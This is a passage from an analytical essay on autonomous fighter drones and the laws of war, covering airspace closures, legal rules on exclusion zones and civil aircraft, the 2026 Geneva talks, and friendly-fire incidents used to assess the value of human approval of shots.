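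India made the same accusation against Pakistan. At a briefing on 9 May, published as the Consulate General of India, Hong Kong's *Transcript of Special briefing on OPERATION SINDOOR* (2025), officers showed a flight-tracking image taken during a high air-defence alert. The airspace on the Indian side of the border was empty because India had closed it, but airliners were still flying between Karachi and Lahore. The officers pointed out an Airbus A320 of the Saudi airline Flynas that landed in Lahore at 21:10. They said Pakistan had launched drones and missiles at 20:30 that evening, and that their own air force had shown restraint.

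Airliners were still flying over Pakistan at about 3 am on 10 May, and the government closed its airspace only after India had struck three air bases, according to Onmanorama's *Flight data shows Pakistan kept airspace open during strikes* (2025). By then most major airlines were avoiding the country voluntarily, OPSGROUP reported, and some European carriers had started a week before the first strikes. India told ICAO on 12 May that it had reopened 25 route segments.

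No airliner was hit during the four days, but India could clear airliners only from its own side of the border, and a missile with a range of 200 kilometres covers both sides. The Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* predicts that borders will become engagement zones perhaps 150 kilometres or more deep. To keep airliners out of such a zone, an air force needs the enemy's aviation authority to close the other half, or enough airlines to stay away.

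### The chance that an airliner is in the way

The Pakistani figure allows a rough estimate of how often a wingman would have an airliner in front of it. Pakistan covers about 800,000 square kilometres, so 57 flights amount to 0.7 per 10,000 square kilometres. If aircraft are spread at random with density *d*, the chance that at least one is inside an area *A* is

1 − e^(−*dA*).

A 60-degree sector reaching 80 kilometres covers about 3,350 square kilometres, which gives a 21 per cent chance that it contains at least one airliner. With 50 flights instead of 57, the chance would be 19 per cent. As a check, if Masood's nine airliners were spread over a strip of border 500 kilometres long and 300 kilometres wide, the density would be 0.6 per 10,000 square kilometres and the chance 18 per cent.

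The table extends the estimate to longer shots and to a sky that nine in ten airliners have left.

| Reach of the sector | Area | Chance of at least one airliner, 57 flights over the country | Same, after nine in ten have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 km | 3,350 km² | 21% | 2% |
| 150 km | 11,800 km² | 57% | 8% |
| 200 km | 20,900 km² | 78% | 14% |

These chances apply to a single moment. If airliners cross the 80-kilometre sector at 900 kilometres per hour in random directions, about five enter it every hour, or 20 during a four-hour patrol. If a closure removed 90 per cent of flights, the patrol would still meet about two, so the machine would still need to recognise civil aircraft unless the closure were nearly complete. An airliner in the sector would be in danger only if the machine misidentified it or lost control of a missile. The risk would also be far higher near a busy route and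 close to zero elsewhere.

### What a declared zone changes in law

Two manuals by groups of experts, neither of them a treaty, are the usual guides to the law on zones. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, which covers war at sea, a state that declares a zone keeps all its legal duties there, and the same law applies inside and outside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the later manual on air and missile warfare, from the Harvard University research programme HPCR (2014), restates and develops San Remo's rules on civil aircraft and zones.

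The air manual allows a warring state to declare an exclusion zone in international airspace if it notifies everyone concerned, leaves neutral countries' airspace alone and makes the zone no larger or longer-lasting than military necessity reasonably requires. A state may go further over its own or enemy territory and enforce a no-fly zone, where aircraft that enter without permission are "liable to be attacked".

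The manual makes that phrase subject to the ordinary rules on lawful targets and precautions, and it prohibits "zones designated for unrestricted air or missile attacks". Without those limits, the phrase would support a machine that fires at everything in the zone. The manual also states that airliners do not lose their protection merely by entering a no-fly or exclusion zone. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that an airliner is not contributing to military action.

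An airliner can lose its protection, for example by carrying troops or refusing an order to land. Even then, an attack is lawful only if nobody can divert or otherwise control the aircraft, the circumstances are grave enough and the expected harm to others is not excessive. An appropriate level of command ought to decide, and someone must warn the crew first if circumstances permit. An autonomous wingman could transmit the warning, but it could hardly count as an appropriate level of command. It is therefore sensible to program autonomous fighters never to attack anything that might be an airliner, whatever zone it is in.

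The manual also has rules that apply to the accusations India and Pakistan exchanged. It forbids a state to direct the movement of civilians to shield its forces. But an attacker must still take every feasible precaution, even if the side under attack fails to protect its own civilians. Pakistan's decision to let airliners keep flying therefore did not reduce India's duties towards them.

A declared zone helps a commander judge what a track is, because most pilots obey the notice and so fewer of the unknown aircraft inside will be civil. How much it helps depends on how many civil flights have actually stopped using the zone, which the commander has to measure by watching the traffic.

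### Ukraine's warning about Russian skies

On 1 September 2026 President Zelensky warned airlines and insurers that Russian skies were "becoming completely unsafe" because Ukrainian drones would be flying there. He added that Ukraine was not threatening "a single civilian aircraft", according to The Insider's *The war Russia started is closing its own sky* (2026). He urged ambassadors in Kyiv and Moscow to inform their capitals.

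Under the air manual, Ukraine may declare a no-fly zone over enemy territory, but it would have to announce the zone's start time, duration and location. Zelensky's address was a general warning without such limits. Neither the warning nor a declared zone would make an airliner over Moscow a target. The Brussels Times' *Zelenskyy wants to block Russian sky* (2026) reports that Ukraine would respond favourably if partners asked it not to disrupt flights at specific times.

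Russia was already closing parts of its airspace. Its airports suspended flights 114 times between 28 June and 28 July, including at least 17 times in Moscow. The suspensions usually lasted several hours, and airliners returned after each one. In November OPSGROUP wrote that most operators avoid Russia but that those still flying there should expect closures at short notice. The main danger to them is that Russian air defence crews may mistake an airliner for a drone, as they did over Grozny in 2024.

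The Insider also relays a report in *The Atlantic* that Ukraine planned to send up to 1,000 cheap AI-guided drones against Moscow in one night, to overwhelm its air defences and stop international flights for a long period. Zelensky feared that the world would see a strike on an airliner as "piracy", but he authorised preparations, which halted in July when the defence minister behind the plan lost his post. The attack would have stopped flights by making the airspace dangerous, so any airliner already in the air when it began would have been caught in it.

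### Baykar's designated airspace

The "designated airspace" Baykar has in mind for its Kizilelma drone may be a free-fire zone, as The Strategist suspects, which the air manual prohibits. The plan could be lawful if the airspace only limits where the drone may operate and the drone must still identify each target as military. The boundary would then be one safeguard among several.

An autonomous fighter would need current information on the boundary of closed airspace. In November 2026, Moldova closed its airspace for about 36 minutes after seven suspected Russian drones crossed the border, OPSGROUP reports. A fighter that missed the notice of reopening would keep treating returning airliners as intruders. This weakens the case for autonomy as an answer to jamming, because a jammed fighter would also miss updates about civil traffic. A safer design would have the fighter's permission to attack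 expire before the closure ends, so that a fighter without contact would fly home.

The closed zone must also be much larger than the area in which the drone may fire. If a missile can travel 100 kilometres and the zone is a square 300 kilometres across, the drone would have to fire from within the central 100-kilometre square, one-ninth of the area, to ensure that no missile could reach traffic outside.

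The air manual also recommends that air traffic services continuously give military commanders information on civil routes, flight plans and identification codes. Countries differ in how well their armed forces and civil controllers cooperate. The Strategist predicts that European countries will require human permission for each shot and suggests that the Kizilelma may appeal to less strict governments. Those governments' armed forces may not cooperate with civil controllers closely enough for safe patrols.

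### Clearing a sky and clearing a city

Airspace can be cleared of civilians faster than a city can, partly because fewer people have to move. A country may have a few dozen or a few hundred aircraft overhead, each with a trained crew in radio contact with a controller, and all of them have to land within hours anyway. A city may hold a million people, many of whom have no car, are ill or refuse to leave their homes. On the morning when the airspace of four countries emptied in half an hour, parents in Minab had about the same time or less to fetch their children from the school that American missiles hit.

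The air manual reflects this difficulty by requiring a state under attack to try to remove civilians from the area around military objectives, but only "to the maximum extent feasible". People who stay behind keep their protection, as does an airliner that strays into a zone. However, an attacker can often see the airliner on a screen but may not know who is still in a cellar.

An evacuated city usually stays empty longer than closed airspace does. Residents who have fled seldom return between air raids, whereas airlines resume flights as soon as a closure notice expires. A force that relies on airspace being free of civil aircraft must therefore keep checking that it is. For tanks in an uninhabited desert, there may be nobody to evacuate and no closure that could lapse.

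## What the law of war requires in the air and on the ground

The First Additional Protocol, the main treaty on targeting, protects civilians on land more explicitly than civilians in the air. Article 49(3) applies its rules on attacks to any warfare that may affect civilians "on land", and to every attack on a land target from the air or the sea. Otherwise it leaves the existing law of air and naval warfare unchanged. An advocate of autonomous fighters could therefore argue that the law allows more freedom in the air, in addition to arguing that there are fewer civilians there.

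### "Feasible" and "reasonable" precautions

The argument would rest on the difference between "feasible" and "reasonable" precautions in Article 57. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective, and take "all feasible precautions" in choosing weapons and tactics to minimise civilian harm. For operations at sea or in the air, a later paragraph requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses.

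Many governments define "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty describes it as slightly less demanding than "feasible". The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, also treats it as a different standard for operations at sea or in the air that have no target on land. *Distinction, Proportionality, and Precautions in Attacks at Sea in the New Era* (Kraska, 2025) calls it a lower standard for navies. There is less guidance on air combat. Queguiner's detailed article on precautions leaves out air and naval warfare and only quotes the treaty paragraph that covers them.

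Even if "reasonable" is a weaker word than "feasible", it gives a wingman little extra freedom. The air manual requires "all feasible precautions" to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective before anyone attacks it, which is much the same standard as for a truck on the ground. Its list of possible evidence includes visual identification, replies to radio warnings, radar and infrared signatures, transponder codes, flight behaviour and air traffic control data. The duty to attack only military objectives also applies in every domain, whatever precautions are reasonable.

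Feasibility also depends on the attacker's equipment. A fighter pilot might consider it too dangerous to approach an unknown aircraft, but a commander can risk an uncrewed wingman. If the drone closes at 500 metres per second, it takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds to get from 80 kilometres away to 10, where a good camera may show what the aircraft is. If the commander could spare the drone and the time, either wording would seem to require the closer look. Drones may therefore raise the standard of verification in the air.

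Kraska adds that more things count as military objectives at sea than on land, including commercial shipping and industries that sustain the enemy's war effort. If a similar rule applied in the air, a cargo plane could be a lawful target because of its freight. But radar cannot show what a plane is carrying, so such a target would be as hard for a machine to judge as the truck.

Of the three countries whose uncrewed jets have fired missiles, Australia has joined the protocol, but the United States and Turkey have not. Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not joined either. Several likely users of autonomous fighters are therefore not bound by the exact wording of Article 57. Customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as binding, still obliges them to distinguish military from civilian targets and to take precautions.

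### Wreckage over populated land

The treaty's rules can also apply in full to an air-to-air shot, because falling wreckage may affect civilians on land. The wreckage of Malaysia Airlines 17 came down over about 50 square kilometres of farmland and villages without killing anyone on the ground. When a bomb destroyed Pan Am 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in 1988, part of the aircraft fell on a street and killed 11 residents.

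The expected number of deaths from falling debris is roughly the population density multiplied by the area in which the debris is lethal. If that area is 2,000 square metres, debris would kill an average of 0.1 people on farmland with 50 inhabitants per square kilometre, and 10 in a city with 5,000. Shooting down a bomber on its way to attack might justify an expected 10 deaths, but shooting down an unarmed surveillance drone probably would not.

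Proportionality is easier to program into a machine for air-to-air combat than for ground attack. Population maps change slowly, so a commander could forbid shots above certain districts before the flight, whereas a ground-attack drone needs current information about who is in the street. These limits would not prevent all civilian harm, since a damaged aircraft can glide for many kilometres and a missile that misses also falls to the ground.

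### The rule in cases of doubt

Under the protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. The rule for objects covers only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If in doubt, the attacker must presume that nobody is using them for military action. This rule protects an aircraft that the attacker knows to be an airliner. It is hard to apply to an unidentified track, because nobody yet knows whether the object normally serves a civilian purpose. But the people aboard may be civilians, and the attacker still has to verify the target.

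Governments disagree about how much doubt is enough to protect a potential target. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after an assessment of the available information, and that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Britain's reservation gives an uncrewed wingman less latitude to attack than a crewed fighter, because the wingman has no crew to protect, unless it is guarding other people.

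Neither position gives a percentage, but a programmer has to choose one. Suppose a machine fires whenever it calculates at least a 95 per cent probability that its target is military, and that its estimate is accurate. If the target could otherwise only be a truck with one civilian driver, each shot at that threshold kills an average of 0.05 civilians. If it could otherwise only be an airliner with 150 people aboard, the average is 7.5. Matching the truck's expected harm would require a threshold of about 99.97 per cent for the airliner. A force that applied the same threshold in both domains would therefore accept far more civilian harm in the air.

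### Airliners, medical flights and neutral aircraft

Airliners have a protection that no treaty gives to buses or trucks. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines 007, the members of ICAO added Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The article, in force since 1998, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and to avoid endangering the people aboard during an interception. A state may order an aircraft to land if it has entered the state's airspace without permission.

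Article 3 bis has two possible gaps. It leaves states' rights under the UN Charter intact, so a government might invoke self-defence against a hijacked airliner. The convention also preserves states' freedom of action in war, and lawyers dispute how much of the article still applies then. ICAO's council nevertheless applied it to Malaysia Airlines 17, which a missile hit over a war zone. Where the article does not apply, distinction and the other rules of the law of war still protect the passengers.

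Medical aircraft are harder for a machine to recognise. Over territory the enemy controls, their protection depends on the enemy's prior consent. Without an agreement, they fly near the front line at their own risk, but an attacker must respect them once it has recognised them. The red cross on the fuselage can't be seen from 80 kilometres away, so the protocol's annex provides for radio messages and transponder codes. An autonomous fighter could use these to identify medical aircraft if it had the right equipment and the list of agreed flights. On the ground, a camera can often see the emblem on an ambulance, though dirt or darkness may hide it.

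Zając's argument permits attacks on any "non-friendly" aircraft in the zone, which would wrongly include neutral military aircraft. A neutral country's surveillance aircraft does not answer friendly IFF queries, but watching the fighting does not by itself make it a lawful target. On 29 September 2022, a Russian Su-27 fired a missile at a British RC-135 in international airspace over the Black Sea and missed. Russia blamed a malfunction, but the BBC reported a year later that the pilot had misread an ambiguous message from a ground controller as permission to fire. A machine that sorted aircraft only into friendly and non-friendly could make the same attack without any misunderstanding, because it would class the RC-135 as non-friendly.

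### The FlyDubai emergency

An airliner can lose its protection because of what the people in the cockpit intend to do, which no sensor can measure directly. On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of FlyDubai Flight 1073, from Dubai to Tel Aviv, stabbed the captain and tried to take control of the Boeing 737. The plane dropped 16,000 feet in just over 30 seconds. Israeli air force staff radioed the cockpit and got no answer, so Israel closed its airspace and sent up fighters, according to Open Magazine's *Israel Was Ready To Shoot Down Flydubai Jet if It Kept Course* (2026), which relays a CBS News report.

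If the airliner had kept coming, the fighters would have entered Jordanian airspace at a predetermined distance to investigate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel was prepared to shoot down flydubai flight amid attempted hijacking*. The pilots would have flown close enough to try to see who was in the cockpit. If they had confirmed a hijacking and the attackers had stayed silent, the matter could have gone to the defence minister and then to the prime minister, who had the final say. Instead, the wounded captain unlocked the cockpit door, passengers overpowered the co-pilot, and two off-duty pilots took over and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. Israel called its jets back once officials knew the airliner was heading for Saudi Arabia.

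Software would have registered the steep dive, the silence and the course towards a city as signs of an attack. All three were real, unlike the descent that the Vincennes crew imagined in 1988. A machine that fired in response could have killed 174 people when passengers were about to regain control. The Israeli plan left time for that because it required new information before moving from one stage to the next. The plan also shows that a human decision can be fast enough. An airliner at 900 kilometres per hour takes ten minutes to cover 150 kilometres, which is enough time to call a prime minister who is already standing by.

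It is uncertain whether an attack would have been lawful. Article 3 bis weighed against it, and Israel would probably have had to claim self-defence. Even under the air manual's wartime rules, attacking an airliner is a last resort, and an appropriate level of command should make the decision. Some national law is stricter. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a statute that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, because the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers to save people on the ground. The court did not object to shooting down an aircraft that carried only the attackers or nobody.

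### Can aircrew surrender?

Zając's premise that the crew of a modern combat aircraft can leave the fight only by bailing out is too strong as a statement of law. The air manual says that aircrew who want to surrender should do everything feasible to make this clear, particularly by radio on a common channel such as a distress frequency. The other side may insist on a reasonable surrender procedure, such as following a fighter to an airfield, and may attack if the crew disobey. The manual also says that in some circumstances the crew may have to parachute to show that they are giving up.

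Aircrews have surrendered in flight when the other side could see them. In May 1943 the crew of a German Ju 88 night fighter defected to Scotland. When two Spitfires intercepted them, the crew lowered the wheels, fired flares and rocked the wings, and the British pilots escorted them to an airfield near Aberdeen.

At long range the premise is much closer to the truth. According to a 1976 US Air Force legal pamphlet, crews do not generally offer to surrender in air combat, and pilots often pursue damaged aircraft until they destroy them because they cannot verify the damage or enforce a surrender. Under the same guidance, pilots must respect an offer made in good faith if the circumstances allow them to enforce it. A machine could monitor the distress frequency too, but it would have to work out which of several tracked aircraft the voice was coming from. If its missile was already halfway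 through a 64-second flight, it could honour the offer only by redirecting or destroying the missile.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* stresses that Article 41 protects anyone whom an attacker *should* recognise as hors de combat in the circumstances, even if the attacker fails to do so. A force that buys a fighter without a radio receiver therefore still has a duty not to attack someone who surrenders by radio, if a crewed fighter in the same place would have heard the surrender.

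A fighter that has fired all its missiles and is fleeing is a harder case. The ICRC's commentary counts a defenceless enemy as hors de combat even if he has not laid down his arms. Wood rejects this because an enemy who has not been captured or incapacitated can still choose to fight. Most air forces would side with Wood on the fleeing fighter, since it can rearm and return within hours. On that view, an autonomous fighter need not make the difficult judgment of whether its target is still armed.

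The rule on parachuting aircrew is easier to automate. Article 42 forbids attacks on anyone descending by parachute from an aircraft in distress. Paratroopers have no such protection, but a machine does not have to tell the two apart if it never attacks anyone descending by parachute. An air-to-air weapon searching for fast aircraft would be unlikely to target parachutists anyway.

Once the airman lands in enemy territory, the enemy must give him an opportunity to surrender before attacking, unless he is evidently committing a hostile act. Sparing him is therefore harder for a machine on the ground than in the air, because a ground-attack drone that found him would have to offer that opportunity, interpret his response and wait for someone to capture him.

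### Limits that the Red Cross wants

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that existing law already strictly limits autonomous weapons but that states need clearer, binding rules. A user who activates such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and so must judge in advance whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC considers this feasible only if tight restrictions reduce the number of possible outcomes. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that merely lock on to a target someone has already chosen, so most air-to-air missiles would not be affected.

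The table applies the proposed restrictions to each domain.

| Proposed restriction | Autonomous fighter | Autonomous ground-attack weapon |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons that target people | Hardly any effect, since it attacks aircraft | Rules out attacks on infantry |
| Only military objectives by nature | Allows fighters and bombers, but not a chartered airliner carrying troops | Allows tanks and military radars, but not supply trucks or most buildings |
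| Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Needs an almost complete closure of the airspace | Mostly limits use to deserts and deserted front lines |
| Limits on duration, scale and area | Allows a brief search but not a long patrol over a wide region | Allows a search around a reported tank column but not across a district |
| Effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate | Rules out fighting on after jamming cuts the link | The same |

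These restrictions would in effect favour air combat, because they rule out attacks on people, trucks and most buildings, which are common targets on the ground but very rare ones in the air. They would still not permit every autonomous attack in the air, or forbid every one on the ground. A tank column in an empty desert would qualify as a target, as would a fighter in an empty sky. The supervision requirement would exclude a wingman drone whose communications are jammed, which is the case where advocates most want autonomy. The ICRC notes that forces today use autonomous weapons mainly against missiles, radars and warships, usually with a person supervising. Attacks on crewed aircraft would go beyond that practice.

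The restriction to military objectives by nature would also not help a machine to tell an A330 tanker from an A330 airliner.

### The Geneva draft and the decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed these limits in Geneva in an expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Under the group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), states "should" limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects".

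A cap on the number of attacks would hardly affect a wingman that carries only a few missiles, but it could seriously restrict a large swarm of ground-attack drones. The phrase "military objects" might help ground attack more. The ICRC reads it as covering only objectives that are military by nature, but the draft omits the words "by nature", and a government could argue that a truck full of shells is a military object while it carries them.

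A later draft dropped the restriction. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the group in August to restore it, giving the example of a bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The ICRC also asked for a ban on weapons that target people. When the chair presented a revised text on 3 September, his summary of the main changes mentioned neither request, according to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing because some delegations would not accept the word "shall". Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers, which would include exports of uncrewed fighters.

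The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the report defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts had required the parts to be functionally integrated. The new wording could cover a radar aircraft, the software that assigns tracks and the wingman that fires, even if each can work without the others, and so could close the gap in rules that apply only to the drone that fires. The definition also depends on whether a system is *capable* of killing without an operator's intervention, so a wingman sent up only to shoot down drones would probably still fall under it, because the same missile can kill a pilot.

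During the talks, delegations also disagreed over how much a human must decide. One objected to wording that would have excluded a weapon from the definition only if people chose both the target and when to engage it, a United Nations transcript shows. Under that wording, a wingman that a pilot orders to attack one particular fighter might have counted as an autonomous weapon because the wingman chooses when to fire. Turkey, where Baykar builds the Kizilelma, stated for the record that the references to human judgement and control set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to another United Nations transcript. On Turkey's reading, a patrol without a continuous radio link could still be permissible.

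In November the parties to the convention met to decide what to do with the report. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. On 21 November they did agree to start developing rules and gave experts two years to draft a text, but they left open whether it will be binding. The United States and Russia have both long opposed a binding treaty.

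The decision favours neither domain. The coming text would favour air combat if the negotiators restored the rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature. That rule would hardly affect the owners of uncrewed fighters, but it would heavily restrict the users of small attack drones. Russia already uses such drones in Ukraine, and it can block the rule because the convention's members decide by consensus.

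## What human approval adds: evidence from friendly fire

Human approval protects people only if the person approving sometimes refuses a shot that the machine would have taken by mistake. A pilot who approves an attack on a track 80 kilometres away sees a symbol, a speed and a label, all from the machine. But the pilot may also know things that nobody entered into the computer, such as that a tanker is late coming home or that the data link has been failing all week.

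Friendly fire is a useful test of how much such knowledge helps. Friendly aircraft carry IFF, the people who might shoot at them can usually see their plans, and somebody can often reach their crews by radio. Human approval ought to work better for them than for unfamiliar aircraft. The record overrepresents failures, though, because crews that correctly refuse to fire on a friendly aircraft rarely make the news.

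### What a refusal is worth

Let *c* be the share of the machine's false alarms that a person catches, and *v* the share of its correct labels that the person wrongly rejects. In the earlier example of a sky with 4 hostile and 16 civil aircraft, the software alone would on average attack 3.8 enemy aircraft and kill 48 people aboard civil ones. With human approval, these figures become 3.8(1 − *v*) and 48(1 − *c*), which are no different if the person approves everything. Someone who catches half the mistakes and rejects one correct label in ten saves an average of 24 lives and lets about 0.4 enemy aircraft go.

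A person acts as a second test, and *c* will be high only if that person has information the machine lacks. Practice at catching errors also matters. About one "hostile" label in 13 is wrong in that busy sky, but only about one in 430 is wrong in the example with 18 hostile and 2 civil aircraft. An operator in the second case could approve shots for a whole war without seeing a wrong label, and would probably stop checking. Approval is therefore likely to be least effective in a nearly empty sky, although fewer lives depend on it there.

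### A visual check over Iraq, 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq when their radars picked up two slow, low-flying aircraft. These were US Army Black Hawk helicopters with 26 people aboard, including British, French and Turkish officers. The F-15 pilots sent identification friend or foe (IFF) queries but got no satisfactory reply. The helicopters were using the wrong code for that area, and the Air Force's investigators never fully explained why the separate, encrypted query also failed.

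The leader then flew past to look and reported Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks, which made them look more like Hinds. The wingman also flew past and radioed that he saw two helicopters, which the leader took as confirmation. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, each pilot fired a missile, killing everyone aboard the helicopters.

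The radar and the IFF queries were automatic, but the pilots identified the helicopters and decided to fire. They had far more time and a far better view than a pilot approving a shot at 80 kilometres. The wingman's second look added little because he had already heard the word "Hind". The crew of an American radar aircraft controlling the area had earlier marked the helicopters as friendly but did not warn the fighters.

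The pilots also expected to be the first coalition aircraft in the zone that morning. Zając's argument relies on a similar assumption about who is inside a closed zone, and a machine programmed with that assumption would have made the same mistake. Better sensors might have helped, since radar can in principle distinguish a Hind's five main rotor blades from a Black Hawk's four.

### Patriot in 2003

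Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years when he described its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Early studies that Hawley worked on found its algorithms too "brittle" for that, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It reversed that instruction after using the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army had thus moved software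 designed for a nearly empty sky into a crowded one, and an exception for autonomous fighters might spread to new settings in the same way.

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes the British inquiry, which found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and got no reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria for covering anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have.

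It is unclear whether the crew authorised the shot or merely failed to stop it. According to the inquiry's summary, the crew launched the missile, but Bode and Watts write that the Army used Patriot in automatic mode in that war.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot died.

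The missile therefore could not have launched without a human's order, but the person who gave it did not know it was a decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Hawley counts two friendly-fire shootdowns in 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, counts three incidents in 12, because it includes an American F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to on 25 March. The pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile, but no one was hurt. Two in 11 is an alarming rate, but with so few engagements the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent.

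After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. In Hawley's view, the rule took Patriot out of the fight, and the Army was lucky that Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. In the formula's terms, the Air Force accepted a very high *v* to prevent another false alarm.

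### The Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, like those Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing at the carrier group.

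The ship's equipment had been unreliable for weeks. The data link that should have shown the positions of friendly aircraft kept failing, and IFF replies went out of date or did not match the tracks. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the shift changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know IFF was faulty. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and they had tagged the two jets "unknown".

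The Navy's investigators found that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available. They called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses a lack of joint training and says that nobody on the cruiser challenged the decision forcefully enough. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the 45 days before the incident with the rest of the group.

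The ship's systems tracked aircraft and matched IFF replies automatically, but the captain decided to fire. The Navy redacted much of the report, so it is unclear whether software or a sailor first mistook the jets for missiles.

The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on the supposed missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for the group's watch nevertheless gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Even a quick order might have come too late to stop the second missile, which followed the first within about a minute, but it could have mattered for a third jet, which the ship targeted but did not fire on. This is discouraging evidence for supervised weapons, because people had the power to stop the shooting and some had noticed the mistake, but nobody gave the order in time.

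### Two unresolved cases from 2026

On 2 March 2026, early in the war with Iran, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all their crews survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot down the jets by mistake. The Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot was responsible and had launched three missiles. That account rests on three unnamed people familiar with initial reports, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service also lists the losses as friendly fire, but that listing does not establish who fired. No investigation report appears to be public.

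If the press account is right, a pilot made the same mistake three times in quick succession, a danger people usually associate with machines. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types carry IFF and that Western procedures normally require a visual check if other means of identification fail. Video of a small explosion suggests a heat-seeking missile, and in TWZ's view the survival of all three crews is consistent with shots from behind with small warheads. The pilot may therefore have been close enough to see the F-15Es. It is unknown how far the F/A-18's computer had identified them or what it displayed.

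Even less is known about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another US aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment that Central Command released two days later. Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) explains that the phrase is the Pentagon's new term for friendly fire in general, so it does not imply that a targeting computer failed. The military has not said whether anything hit the jet. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that Iran's armed forces said another F-16 had shot it down, while an Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account. The investigation is still open, and nothing published so far shows which steps were automatic.

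| Aircraft lost | Basis of the account | Automatic steps | Information that could have stopped the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Black Hawks, 1994 | Official investigation | Radar tracking, IFF queries | The radar aircraft's knowledge of the helicopters |
| Tornado, 2003 | British inquiry | Tracking, classification as a missile, perhaps the launch | A valid IFF reply |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Hawley's account, which draws on the Army's inquiry | A false track, the launch once launchers were ready, homing | That the batteries were in automatic mode |
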